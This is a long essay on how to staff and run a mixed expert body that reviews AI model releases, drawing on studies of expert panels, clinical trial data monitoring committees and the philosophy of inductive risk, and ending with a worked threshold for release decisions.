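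Moats and colleagues favour leaving terms open. They argue that settling meanings in advance favours fields that start from first principles over fields that start from cases, and prevents disagreements that might have improved the question. Their evidence comes mostly from their own attempt to map research on AI ethics. Moats, a sociologist, told a meeting that he could not make a map that "works", and a colleague who specialises in the quantitative study of science asked what he meant. Moats turned out to want a map that showed camps in conflict. The colleague joked that Moats was looking for controversy, and an anthropologist who would not normally have attended such a technical meeting asked whether the colleague was looking for harmony. After this exchange, the group stopped looking for a single correct map and decided to use its maps to start discussions.

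This is fairly persuasive about research, but unlike a research team, a panel reviewing a scheduled release can't change its question halfway through. A sensible compromise would be to leave the wording open while members examine the evidence and fix it before the vote.

### Trading zones

People can also work together without sharing a language. The historian of physics Peter Galison compared scientists from different fields to peoples who meet to trade, and called such settings trading zones. Traders can settle an exchange without understanding each other's view of the world. If they keep meeting, they may develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trade, which may grow into a creole, a full language. *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* (Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues, 2013) cites his example of radar, which scientists,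 engineers and military experts developed together during the Second World War.

Michael Gorman, a psychologist, refined the idea with Collins and Evans. They asked whether the parties cooperate willingly or under coercion, and whether they keep separate cultures or end up with one. This gives four types of trading zone, which might look like this in a mixed body:

| | Members keep separate cultures | Members end up with one culture |
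|---|---|---|
| Willing cooperation | *Fractionated:* engineers and lawyers think as before, and an interpreter or a shared document connects them | *Inter-language:* the members' common language grows into a new field |
| Coercion | *Enforced:* engineers fill in an ethics form because they must, without caring what it is for | *Subversive:* everyone has to argue in terms of test scores, until other ways of arguing disappear |

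A mixed body should normally aim for the fractionated type, which preserves its members' different perspectives. But it needs more than trade, because its members have to endorse the same verdict, while traders can leave with different goods and different ideas of what the exchange was about.

### Documents that everyone can use

Groups that keep their own vocabularies often cooperate through something they can all use. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, called this a boundary object. They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted data for his theories about evolution and the environment. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and the amateur collectors enjoyed camping and adding to their collections. Grinnell gave the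 collectors strict but simple instructions for preserving and labeling animals. He let them keep their own reasons for collecting and did not try to interest everyone in his theories.

A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, yet stable enough for all to recognise as the same thing. Star and Griesemer distinguish four kinds. A repository, such as a library, lets each group take what it wants. A standardised form is used to collect the same information from people in different places. An ideal type, such as a diagram or the concept of a species, is vague enough to fit many cases without describing any of them exactly. Coincident boundaries are objects that share an outline but have different contents. The collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same state border.

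A risk matrix, a grid that rates each hazard for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, works rather like a standardised form. The engineer can supply the likelihoods from test results, the lawyer can look for hazards severe enough to create a legal duty, and the ethicist can check whose injuries count as severe. But the matrix can hide a dispute. If the engineer rates a hazard 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the ethicist rates it 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, multiplying the ratings gives both a score of 10. The summary shows only that score, although the engineer fears a rare catastrophe and the ethicist fears a frequent minor harm, which call for different safeguards.

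A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, which gives members from every field the same outline. The engineer examines the claims about hacking, the lawyer reads the document as a record of reasonable care, and the ethicist asks what "acceptably safe" means in the main claim. The group can miss a risk when each member approves one part and nobody checks how the parts fit together. For example, the engineer may have confirmed that the model is harmless behind a certain filter, while the lawyer's part describes a product whose customers can switch the filter off.

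A written scenario resembles an ideal type. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, describe more than 70 ethics workshops that they ran for engineering teams at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. Each workshop used a story about the team's own technology, set in the future, and participants argued from the position of a user, a regulator or somebody trying to misuse it. The facilitators thought that tailoring the story to the team's project contributed most to a workshop's success. Stories set too far ahead lost their connection with the engineers' daily decisions. A vivid story can also mislead a panel, because members who agree about the person in it may never discover that they would disagree about a different person's case.

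A finished object, such as a map, can completely hide the arguments behind it. When Moats and colleagues mapped papers on artificial intelligence and ethics, they argued about which of two search methods was more faithful to the field. Searching for papers that mentioned both terms found 1,287, while scoring papers on a longer list of terms found 5,455. Nobody could see that argument in the finished map, and the focus groups treated it as a single coherent picture and spent much of their time criticising what it left out.

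Isto Huvila, whose work on archaeological reports appears in doc.surf's *boundary object*, argues that creating a boundary object is always to some degree an exercise of dominance. The developer normally writes the safety case and, by choosing its main claim, largely decides what the panel will argue about. A panel could counter this by noting beside each contested entry what the members take it to mean.

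### Five French expert panels

The most detailed account of the people who run expert meetings comes from France, where the health research institute INSERM developed a method for reviewing the science on a public problem. The agricultural research institute INRA later adopted the method. A public authority asks a question, and managers at the institute search the literature and recruit scientists from the relevant disciplines. Each scientist reviews the publications in one field. The managers and scientists then combine these reviews into a summary for the authority.

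A 2023 study compared five of these reviews, on workplace stress, eating habits, fruit and vegetables, harm reduction among drug users, and pain in animals. Its author chose fairly old cases so that people would speak freely. The author interviewed seven managers and the three scientists who had helped lead the INRA panels, and read the minutes and final reports. Of the 119 panel members, 46 answered an online questionnaire.

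The panels had difficulty talking across disciplines. Members of the stress panel understood "stress" differently, and members of the fruit and vegetables panel disagreed about how much evidence it takes to conclude that something has an effect. Another obstacle was that some scientists were afraid to take a public position. A manager complained that scientists avoided discussing the role of supermarkets in food prices and "hid behind" the lack of empirical studies.

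Managers began to deal with both obstacles when they selected members. They looked above all for scientific competence, judged by publications, but also for people who would do the work and accept a compromise after debate. They tried to include rival schools of thought as well as different disciplines. The animal pain panel started with mostly livestock specialists. Publications from cognitive science arrived late, and the real debate began only then, so the panel ran out of time to finish it. Selecting for open-mindedness seems riskier, because it could easily exclude a stubborn member who happens to be right. One manager suspected that scientists who often took positions in the media were less open-minded, and others thought the same of some scientists late in their careers.

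Managers opened the debate by asking each scientist to present the literature of one field to the whole panel. Colleagues from other fields could then object, for example, that a correlation did not hold up statistically. Managers also gave members a common frame for reading studies, circulated members' declarations of interests, and asked them to justify leaving publications out. One manager described telling experts who dismissed a rival theory that their job was to review every current hypothesis. The managers drafted the summary, and members criticised it freely because the managers were not senior scientists. If the managers wrote that everyone disagreed about something, members would protest that this was not entirely true and start to explain.

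Managers used different methods to close the debate. They calmed heated members and ruled out claims that had no support in peer-reviewed journals. They asked one member from a neighbouring field and one from a distant field to reread a chapter. Sometimes they brought in an eminent outsider. When an expert threatened to quit after eighteen months, a manager warned that people would wonder why the objection had come so late and that leaving would amount to "shooting yourself in the foot". If members still disagreed, the report presented both interpretations.

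Some of these techniques improve understanding by making members explain themselves to somebody who may not share their assumptions. They include presentations, the common reading frame, questions about omitted work and rereading by a distant colleague. The draft summary also does this, as long as members correct it and don't just soften it.

The warning about reputation secured agreement without weakening the expert's objection, and it made readers of the report less likely to hear of that objection. Bringing in an eminent outsider can also end an argument without showing who has the better reasons. One manager said she "wouldn't think twice" when choosing between a prominent epidemiologist's opinion and a panel member's.

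The usefulness of other techniques depends on the case. Ruling out unpublished claims worked well when members believed from everyday experience that the French had given up regular meals, because sociological studies found that 90% still ate three a day. On an AI panel, the same rule could exclude an evaluator's warning that a test had recently stopped working, and no experiment could confirm an ethicist's view on who should bear a risk. Declarations of interests help members decide how much to trust a colleague, but one scientist with a declared link to an interest group kept quiet, and the panel did not hear what that scientist knew.

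The study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether panels that used these techniques reached better conclusions. It shows only that the managers, who had a report to deliver, found the techniques helpful.

### The manager as translator

None of the seven managers had contributory expertise in the disciplines their panels needed. Most had trained in biomedical or agricultural science, and they knew how to search databases, lead a discussion and edit a text. The study treats them as interactional experts who learned by running panels and reflecting on what went wrong. It presents this as evidence against Collins and Evans's view that such expertise requires long immersion in one field. That conclusion seems too strong, because a manager who spots a real gap, such as a theory missing from a review, may not know whether specialists still take the theory seriously.

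Managers often had to earn the scientists' respect. On one early project the scientists saw no use for the managers apart from booking rooms, and a colleague recalled an inexperienced manager who was "taken hostage by the group". Yet whoever drafts the summary has considerable influence over it. One manager remembered weighing each word of a tiny paragraph on supervised injection sites.

A mixed body would probably benefit from a permanent secretariat that translates between its members' fields. The staff could carry lessons from one review to the next, which matters when a release gives a panel weeks instead of eighteen months. The members should approve the wording of every contested passage themselves, so that the staff don't decide the panel's conclusions.

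### Ethicists inside technical teams

Some ethicists and social scientists have joined the teams they wanted to understand. Gorman and colleagues describe Shannon Conley, a political scientist with no background in genetics, who spent three months in a Vancouver laboratory that studied prenatal diagnosis. Its members feared at first that she had come to look for damaging information about them. She gained their trust partly by learning a standard technique for copying DNA, and she did it so well that her mentor photographed the result as an example for others. She also asked about the researchers' practice of taking and analysing samples of one another's blood, which had rested on largely unspoken agreements. The laboratory responded by adopting explicit rules.

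In another laboratory, Erik Fisher, a humanities scholar, asked questions that prompted a researcher to try a different compound, which increased the yield. Antonio Calleja-López, a philosophy student, made microscope tips for a solar-cell group in Arizona. He had less to change because the group already thought about the social purpose of its work.

These cases make it plausible that an outsider's questions can change technical work. However, several of the people who report the cases also took part in them, and Gorman and colleagues present the expected benefits, better ethical reflection and better science, as hypotheses that still need testing. They also warn that an embedded outsider may "go native", which would be a serious problem for someone who later has to judge the team's product.

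Three months is much shorter than Collins's decade among physicists, so a 2019 chapter proposed the term "interactional competence" for these cases. It means knowing enough, and conversing well enough, to ask questions that make researchers reflect on ethical and social matters as they work. The distinction helps in deciding whom to appoint. Interactional competence is probably enough for an ethicist who advises a team, because the engineers can work out the answers. A voting member of a mixed body must also judge whether those answers are good, which takes something closer to Collins's fluency, at least in the tests under review.

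### Lessons from teams that build AI

Lange and colleagues used facilitators' notes, interviews and observations of ten Google workshops to identify 23 kinds of failure in discussions between ethicists and engineers. When technical jargon took over, participants compared engineering solutions and lost sight of the ethical question. Words like "deontology" alienated the engineers, so the facilitators learned to express the same ideas in plain language. Some facilitators lost credibility by suggesting machine-learning ideas that practitioners had abandoned several years earlier, and the mood in the room visibly changed. To recover, they had to admit the limits of their knowledge, often with help from a more technical colleague.

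Teams that worked well together sometimes had thinner ethical discussions, because members felt they had more to lose by disagreeing. Teams whose members were most comfortable saying what they thought produced the most elaborate ethical frameworks. Even a friendly panel may therefore need somebody to ask for objections. But the teams had volunteered, the facilitators were assessing their own programme, and nobody formally measured the outcomes, so the list of failures is more useful as warnings than as evidence of how common each failure is.

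Jensen and Murthy found that misunderstandings can also persist when disciplines divide the work between them. An engineer told them that engineers just try to solve problems, while "the social science team takes care of people". When work is divided this way, neither side has much need to use the other's terms, so misunderstandings rarely come to light. Jensen and Murthy recommend making the disciplines rely on each other's work. Moats and colleagues did something similar when their social scientists helped to design database searches and their computer scientists helped to interpret texts. A mixed body could try this on a small scale by having the ethicist present the hacking results and the engineer present the argument about fairness, with each listening for mistakes in the other's presentation.

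Exercises like these take time that few institutions reward. One of Jensen and Murthy's interviewees said that interdisciplinary projects took longer and earned no credit. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the gap between computer science and its social critics comes partly from how institutions organise research. A company or government that wants its panel members to understand one another will have to pay them for meetings devoted to that purpose, where no decisions are made.

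## Which disciplines sit on the body and what the ethicist or lawyer adds

Each discipline on a mixed body brings another vocabulary for the other members to learn, so every seat needs a justification. Members of data monitoring committees largely agree that these committees need clinicians, statisticians and people who know how trials work, but they disagree about ethicists. Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 committee members from nine countries for *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*. Some said ethicists are unnecessary, others said some trials need them, and others said every committee should have one.

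Eleven of the 22 interviewees had trained mainly in medicine, seven in statistics or mathematics, three in biomedical science and one in ethics. Four served on their committees as ethicists, so at least three of them had no academic qualification in ethics. Even qualified ethicists may be invited for reasons other than their training. One interviewee with extensive training in ethics believed the invitations had come "because I could move things along".

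### Whether a committee needs an ethicist

The best argument against a seat for an ethicist is that others already oversee the ethics of a trial. A research ethics committee reviews the plan before the trial starts, and the DMC then has the narrower job of deciding whether the data justify continuing. Clinicians and statisticians also learn some research ethics in their training. One statistician, who lectures other statisticians on the subject, called ethics "the responsibility of everybody on the committee".

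Some interviewees feared that an ethicist would prolong or derail discussions mostly about clinical data. A clinician asked where the list of members would end, since regulatory officers could claim a seat on the same grounds. Another thought it wasteful to keep an ethicist "hanging around just in case something bizarre" happened. The committee could call one in if needed, and six of the thirteen charters that Eckstein and colleagues examined let the DMC consult or appoint extra experts.

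But members can call in an ethicist only after they notice an ethical problem. Shah, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Issues Faced by Data Monitoring Committees*, analysed the same project's interviews and found that members mentioned 19 distinct duties but rarely mentioned some of the ethical ones. When all members share a duty, each can easily assume that somebody else is handling it.

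*Appendix 3. Codebook* (2024), the researchers' list of interview themes, includes problems that members may face, such as balancing participants' interests against society's, deciding what participants have a right to know, and considering whether to disregard a stopping boundary, the statistical limit for when to consider ending the trial. Statistics can inform these decisions but cannot settle them. Shah and colleagues found that the decisions sometimes left members with strong negative emotions. Even so, some members did not see a need for ethicists or ethics training, because they thought the work called for good judgment more than expertise in ethics.

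Other interviewees wanted an ethicist only for certain trials, such as those that involve vulnerable people, give some patients a placebo or deliberately infect volunteers. Ethicists who understand trials are scarce, so it makes sense to send them where hard decisions are likely. Official advice is mostly similar. The FDA suggests considering a medical ethicist when a trial carries unusually high risks or has broad implications for public health, and says that person should know how trials are designed and interpreted. At a 2015 meeting, the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership, proposed an ethicist "when the possibility of difficult decisions arising seems high" (CTTI, 2015).

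Somebody then has to predict, before the trial starts, whether it will produce a difficult decision. An ethicist told Hinga and colleagues that stopping rules may lack detail at first and that questions arise once the research is under way. This is the best reason to give every committee an ethicist. Any DMC may have to weigh the interests of people now in a trial against those of future patients, and a permanent member can point out a problem that nobody thought to refer to an expert.

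The interviewees who favoured this option drew on their own experience. A statistician said that the bioethicists on past committees had always been active and had "brought up really important questions". A clinician who monitored HIV trials in poorer countries recalled debates about whether a placebo was acceptable there, and had learned some basic principles from the ethicists. These are good examples of what an ethicist contributes, but people who want ethicists only for difficult trials would also have appointed one to the HIV trials.

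Interviewees with academic training in ethics generally wanted ethicists on DMCs. Hinga and colleagues found no clear pattern in the others' views, even when they compared those who had worked with an ethicist and those who had not. If ethicists were obviously useful, we might expect people who had worked with one to be more enthusiastic. But with only 22 interviewees, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

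The statistician who called ethics everybody's responsibility also described an ideal committee, in which each member knew enough about the others' fields to discuss what mattered in them. A visitor would need "several minutes and maybe most of an hour" to work out who was the ethicist, who the clinician and who the statistician. The remark shows that an experienced member thinks such fluency is possible and worth having, but it isn't evidence that such a committee makes better decisions.

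It also does not settle whether the ethicist was necessary. If nobody can pick out the ethicist, the committee might manage without one, or the other members might have learned their ethics by sitting beside one. The same statistician recalled that in the early 1970s, when there were fewer trials, members had time to teach one another. An ethicist who sounds just like the clinicians may also have lost the outsider's perspective that Plaisance and Kennedy wanted to protect.

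### What changes when the subject is AI

The argument that somebody else has already dealt with the ethics is much weaker for AI. A DMC oversees a trial whose plan an ethics committee has approved and whose participants have normally agreed to take part. A body reviewing the release of an AI model usually has neither safeguard, so it has to do some of the ethics committee's work as well as the DMC's. An advanced model also meets the FDA's criterion of broad public consequences. Even someone who would appoint ethicists to only a few DMCs should therefore want one on a body that reviews AI releases.

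The case for a lawyer is similar. A DMC can leave most legal questions to the sponsor and the regulator, and the clinician who objected to keeping an ethicist waiting expected to need legal advice only in the same bizarre cases. But legal questions are likely to come up in every AI review. A lawyer can tell the other members which matters the law has already decided, so that they don't debate whether the company should report an incident when the law requires it to. The lawyer can also help write conditions that someone can check later. For example, "suspend accounts within 24 hours of a confirmed attack" is far easier to enforce than "monitor for misuse".

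Having a lawyer on the body creates a risk that the other members will treat "lawful" as meaning "acceptable". Where few laws cover AI, a company could meet every legal duty and still expose people to a serious danger. The ethicist is the obvious member to object, which is one reason not to give both seats to one person.

Finding a suitable ethicist may be harder for an AI risk body than for a clinical trial. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, points out that clinical and research ethics have standardised training, recognised professional roles and textbooks, while AI ethics is much less settled. A body can therefore infer little about what a candidate can do from the title "AI ethicist". It would learn more by giving candidates an old evaluation report and asking them to write what they would want to know before approving the release.

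### How members are found and trained

Most of the people Hinga and colleagues interviewed had joined DMCs because a colleague or collaborator recommended or invited them. They seldom had to apply or attend an interview, and this made DMCs look like closed clubs. Only two mentioned competitive selection or a regulator that had rejected a study team's nominee.

CTTI's survey in late 2014 found much the same. Of 72 DMC members, 74% said a sponsor had contacted them, and 39% said a current member or chair had asked them to join. Among 49 people who organised DMCs, 22% searched the literature for candidates and 2% looked among people who had taken a training programme. Most relied on reputation, recommendations or previous service. In one of CTTI's focus groups, DMC members said knowing someone who likes you should not be the only standard for being chosen.

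When sponsors recruit people they have worked with, they know whether those people read the papers and keep secrets. But personal recruitment favours the disciplines that organisers already know. As Hinga and colleagues note, organisers who know few ethicists may struggle to find a qualified one. An AI company that recruits through its own engineers would probably find excellent engineers but choose an ethicist simply because the engineers had heard of them.

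Training is also rare. Hinga and colleagues cite CTTI's finding that only 8% of the DMC members surveyed, about six of 72, had any formal training for the role. Since people could forward the survey invitation freely, nobody knows how well the respondents represented DMC members in general. But the interviews also suggest that training is rare. Only one of the 22 interviewees mentioned specific training for DMC work, and it was a course in biostatistics. Of the 49 organisers in the survey, 20 said they never offered training and four said they always did.

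None of this shows that untrained members decide badly, because nobody compared them with trained ones. Most were highly experienced in their own fields, but experience as a doctor doesn't teach someone how to act on confidential, incomplete results. The statistician who had learned on the job in the 1970s thought that the growing number of trials no longer left time to learn that way.

The Society for Clinical Trials' *SCT DMC Training Initiative* is a plan to address both problems with recorded lectures and a registry that sponsors could search for members instead of relying on word of mouth. Newcomers would also serve as full members alongside a mentor, and an ethicist's mentor would usually be the chair. An AI body could copy the registry fairly easily. Mentoring will take longer to establish, since few people have yet reviewed enough AI releases to teach others.

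### Patients and members of the public

Some useful members have no relevant discipline. Hinga and colleagues' interviewees valued members from the places where a trial was running, who could tell the data monitoring committee (DMC) what had happened there. One clinician called them "the eyes outside", and another called them a "reality check". In one international trial, a national ethics committee withheld approval until the DMC included a citizen of its country. A trial may cover too many countries to give each one a seat, and an AI model may be available in far more.

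Patients rarely sit on DMCs in Britain, partly because organisers assume the statistics would be too difficult for them. Allaway, Soulsby and colleagues (2026), in *Including patient and public contributors on clinical trial Independent Data Monitoring Committees*, tested that assumption in four trials at the Southampton Clinical Trials Unit. Each committee gained one member of the public. Before the first meeting, the new member had introductory sessions on the trial, the committee's job and the statistics, and then went through the data report with a statistician.

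The new members raised important points that the professionals apparently had not, and none of these points required medical training. One member asked a question that led staff to discover that some data were wrong. Another saw that the ethnicity of five patients was missing and explained why it was important, so the unit asked the hospitals for the information. A third suggested an addition to a table, and the other committee members agreed.

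The results are encouraging, but the test was easy. The unit that designed the programme also evaluated it, using questionnaires after the first meetings. For the pilot, it chose a trial with a simple design and a contributor known to be confident. The lead investigator of a further trial refused to take part, fearing that a layperson could not follow the clinical discussion, so the pilot did not include the committee where a public member might have struggled most.

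Ellenberg, Sugarman and Zatzick write in *Including Stakeholder Perspectives* that a patient representative may be especially important in pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care and focus on outcomes that matter to patients. Releasing an AI model resembles a pragmatic trial in that ordinary people will use the model in ways no one set up in a laboratory.

A public member's fresh view may not last. *EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development*, guidance on including patients in research ethics committees, mentions the argument that patient members lose some of their value after a few months, once they are used to research. Yet complete newcomers can find it hard to join the ethical discussion. A body has to train its public members enough to follow a report and replace them before they start to read it as the engineers do.

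### Choosing members for a company's board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) examine the choices an AI company faces when setting up a board to promote ethical behaviour. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also want members to differ in gender, race and where they live, and to adequately represent historically marginalised communities, partly because a varied group is more likely to spot an unfamiliar risk.

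How senior the members should be is harder to judge. Executives are more likely to listen to senior members, which matters a lot when a board can only advise. But senior people are hard to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. Famous members bring publicity, but very controversial ones can discredit the whole board. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following internal petitions against two members.

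Schuett and colleagues think a special formation committee should often choose the first members, because the task takes time and expertise. They note that a board is more independent if it appoints its own later members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction one appointment at a time. But the experience of DMCs suggests that members who choose their successors may choose their friends. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, reduces this risk a little by letting the public suggest candidates.

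Members also need time. The first ethics board at Axon, which supplies police forces, had two official meetings a year. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's board work part-time, reportedly for six-figure pay. Schuett and colleagues argue that complex, high-stakes cases call for a larger commitment, though few qualified people are free to work full-time. Two meetings a year would certainly be too few for a body that reviews every major release, whatever its members' expertise.

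These recommendations are sensible, but they are based on argument and a few examples. Schuett and colleagues did not compare boards with different members to see which reduced risk.

### When one profession claims both kinds of expertise

Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, give a reason to be cautious about saving seats by appointing people who can cover both the technical and the ethical side. They studied how the European Union tried to turn general principles of AI ethics into practical guidelines. The European Group on Ethics and the High-Level Expert Group on AI started the process, and other expert groups then negotiated guidelines for particular industries.

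Gamerdinger and Willers used interviews and internal documents to follow negotiations over AI ethics in the insurance industry, where participants drew on both technical and ethical expertise. The structure of the process favoured a professional group with a recognised claim to "hybrid expertise". That group used the process to "solve" AI ethics for the industry and strengthen its own position there. This differs from the common worry that politicians will use ethics experts to justify what they already want.

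Gamerdinger and Willers also argue that the process could not accommodate conflicts between the people it affected. An insurer and a customer whose premium rises because of a model's prediction may want different things. If a single profession offers a technical definition of fairness, the guidelines can be finished without resolving the customer's complaint.

A mixed body needs members who understand both sides, but engineers may trust such members on ethics while ethicists trust them on engineering, so nobody tests their knowledge of either field. Before an appointment, specialists from each field should question the candidate on their own subject, much as judges do in the imitation game. The body should also keep at least one member whose main field is ethics and who gains nothing from a particular profession defining the answer.

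Having a seat doesn't guarantee influence. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group called its guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", while also judging them the best in the world. The same member dismissed their guiding idea, "trustworthy AI", as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, but the phrase stayed in the title. Somebody on a mixed body should raise this kind of objection, since a company can hide behind the supposed trustworthiness of its product.

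### Five seats for a body reviewing an advanced model

Suppose a body with five seats has to review the model that completed 6 of 40 hacking tasks. The first seat should go to an evaluator, somebody who builds and runs such tests. Only a person who has done this work is likely to know whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. An evaluator will probably have a conflict of interest, because the field is small and many good candidates will have worked for the developer or a rival. The FDA says that DMC members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. The same rule seems worth adopting here, even though it would exclude some of the best evaluators.

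A working security specialist should have the second seat. The evaluator can explain what the six successes show about the model, and the security specialist can explain what a criminal could do with them. The clinician on a DMC, who knows the disease, has roughly the same job. A security specialist can't say much about a model that might help to design a pathogen, so the seat should go to a different specialist when the main danger under review changes. The drawback is that each new specialist has to learn how the other members talk.

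That leaves no seat for a statistician, which is a real drawback because DMC members consider statisticians essential. It is acceptable here because 40 pass-or-fail tasks are simpler to analyse than a trial with repeated interim analyses. The evaluator should have solid statistical training, and an independent statistician could prepare the figures without being a member, as often happens on DMCs. If the developer's tests became much more complicated, a statistician should get the next seat.

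The third seat goes to a lawyer, preferably one who has worked alongside an evaluation team. The lawyer knows the company's duties and can turn a vague worry into a condition that somebody can check. But the body then has to resist the habit of asking only whether the release is legal.

The fourth member is an ethicist, who asks who would bear the risk of an attack and whether they would get anything in exchange. The ethicist should also notice when a technical recommendation depends on an unstated moral premise, such as that a small harm to many people matters less than a large benefit to a few. Adding an ethicist will make meetings longer, and the other members may start leaving ethics to the ethicist, so each of them should have to give their own reasons for thinking the risk acceptable or not.

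The last seat should go to a member of the public whom an attack could hurt, perhaps the manager of a small clinic that cannot afford a security team. The manager could tell the others how long the clinic could keep treating patients without its computers, which no hacking test measures. Training would take several sessions, judging by Southampton, and one manager cannot speak for everyone the model might affect. A fairly short term on the body would help, because a new manager would ask questions that the last one had stopped asking.

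## Where technical findings end and value judgments begin

An obvious way for these five members to divide the work is by expertise. The evaluator and the security specialist estimate how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and the lawyer, the ethicist and the clinic manager decide whether that risk is acceptable. This prevents an engineer who wants the release from presenting that wish as a finding, and an ethicist who dislikes the company from making the test results look worse.

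Governments have long relied on a similar arrangement, which Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, calls "speaking truth to power". Experts establish the facts without political influence, and the facts then limit what politicians can do. She thinks disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl have cast doubt on this model. An older objection, which applies even when nothing goes wrong, is that the engineers cannot finish their half of the work without deciding how bad various mistakes would be.

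### How sure is sure enough

The classic version of this objection comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses, which is part of science itself. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. Earlier arguments had pointed to scientists' choice of problems and their prejudices, but Rudner found these weak because choosing a problem comes before the science and a good scientist tries to keep prejudice out.

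Suppose the company's policy forbids releasing any model that can complete more than 30% of hacking tasks like the ones in the test. The model completed 6 of 40, or 15%, but it might have done better on another 40. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows for such luck, runs from about 7% to 29%, so the evaluator can report that the model is under the limit. If she requires 99% confidence instead, the interval widens to about 6% to 34%, and she can't report that. The test results don't determine which level she should use, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the three levels that scientists normally choose.

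Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that was sure enough, and whether they had consciously asked how sure they needed to be.

### Reporting a probability instead

The evaluator could try to avoid the problem by reporting how likely the model is to be dangerous and leaving the rest to her colleagues. Rudner's answer is that if she reports a probability of 5%, she has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so she has still had to decide that her evidence is good enough.

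Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a test on a sample. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will therefore mislead one of them, so the scientist should give both the probability that it is safe and let each decide.

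A mixed body faces this difficulty even when it has only one decision to make, because other people will read its findings. If the evaluator writes that the model "cannot carry out serious attacks", a hospital may rely on that sentence when it connects the model to patient records, even though she meant only that the evidence was good enough for a limited trial. That seems a good reason to follow Jeffrey's advice.

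Jeffrey's answer to Rudner is less satisfying, because somebody still has to write down a number. Jeffrey admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest against his view, and that scientists don't work this way. Physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws and do not attach a probability to them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. If a panel's template offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an evaluator who hesitates between "low" and "medium" has to consider which mistake would be worse.

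### Values in the choice of method

Philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s tried to protect science from outside influences by arguing that anything might inspire a hypothesis, but only reason and evidence should justify it. Douglas rejects this ideal in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that scientists run inductive risks, or risks of error, when they choose a method and classify what they observe, long before they accept a conclusion.

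The hacking test involves many such choices. Suppose that in four of the 34 failures the model wrote a working attack, but a tester had to restart a crashed tool before the attack would run. If the evaluator counts these as successes, the score rises from 15% to 25%, and the upper end of the 95% interval reaches 40%, well over the company's limit. A stricter definition of success makes false alarms less likely but makes the body more likely to miss a dangerous model.

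The number of attempts matters even more. If the model had an independent 15% chance of completing each task on every try, it would complete about 80% of the tasks at least once in ten tries. One try may be a fair test of an assistant that somebody uses at work, but a criminal can keep trying. So by the time the ethicist receives a figure of 15%, the evaluator has made several decisions about which errors to risk, perhaps without noticing.

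The figure is still a matter of fact. Once the testers have fixed the number of attempts and defined success, whether the model completes a task doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But the simple division of labour has failed, because the testers did part of the ethicist's job when they made those choices.

### A threshold for release

Even when the members all accept a probability, they need a way to turn it into a decision. The standard rule, which Jeffrey uses, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. A threshold for releasing a model follows from this rule in a few lines.

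Let H be the cost of releasing a dangerous model, D the cost of withholding a safe one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Assume that releasing a safe model and withholding a dangerous one cost nothing. Releasing then has an expected cost of p × H, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. The body should withhold the model when

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Adding p × D to both sides gives p × (D + H) > D, so the body should withhold when

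p > D / (D + H).

Suppose the ethicist and the evaluator agree that there is a 5% probability that the model is dangerous. The ethicist thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the evaluator thinks it would be 9 times as bad. With D set at 1, their calculations look like this:

| | Ethicist | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of danger | 5% | 5% |
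| H, when D is 1 | 99 | 9 |
| Threshold | 1/100 = 1% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Vote | Withhold | Release |

They agree on all the facts and still vote differently. Another round of tests would not help unless it moved their shared estimate below 1% or above 10%. They need to discuss what an attack on a hospital would do and what people would lose by waiting for a useful product.

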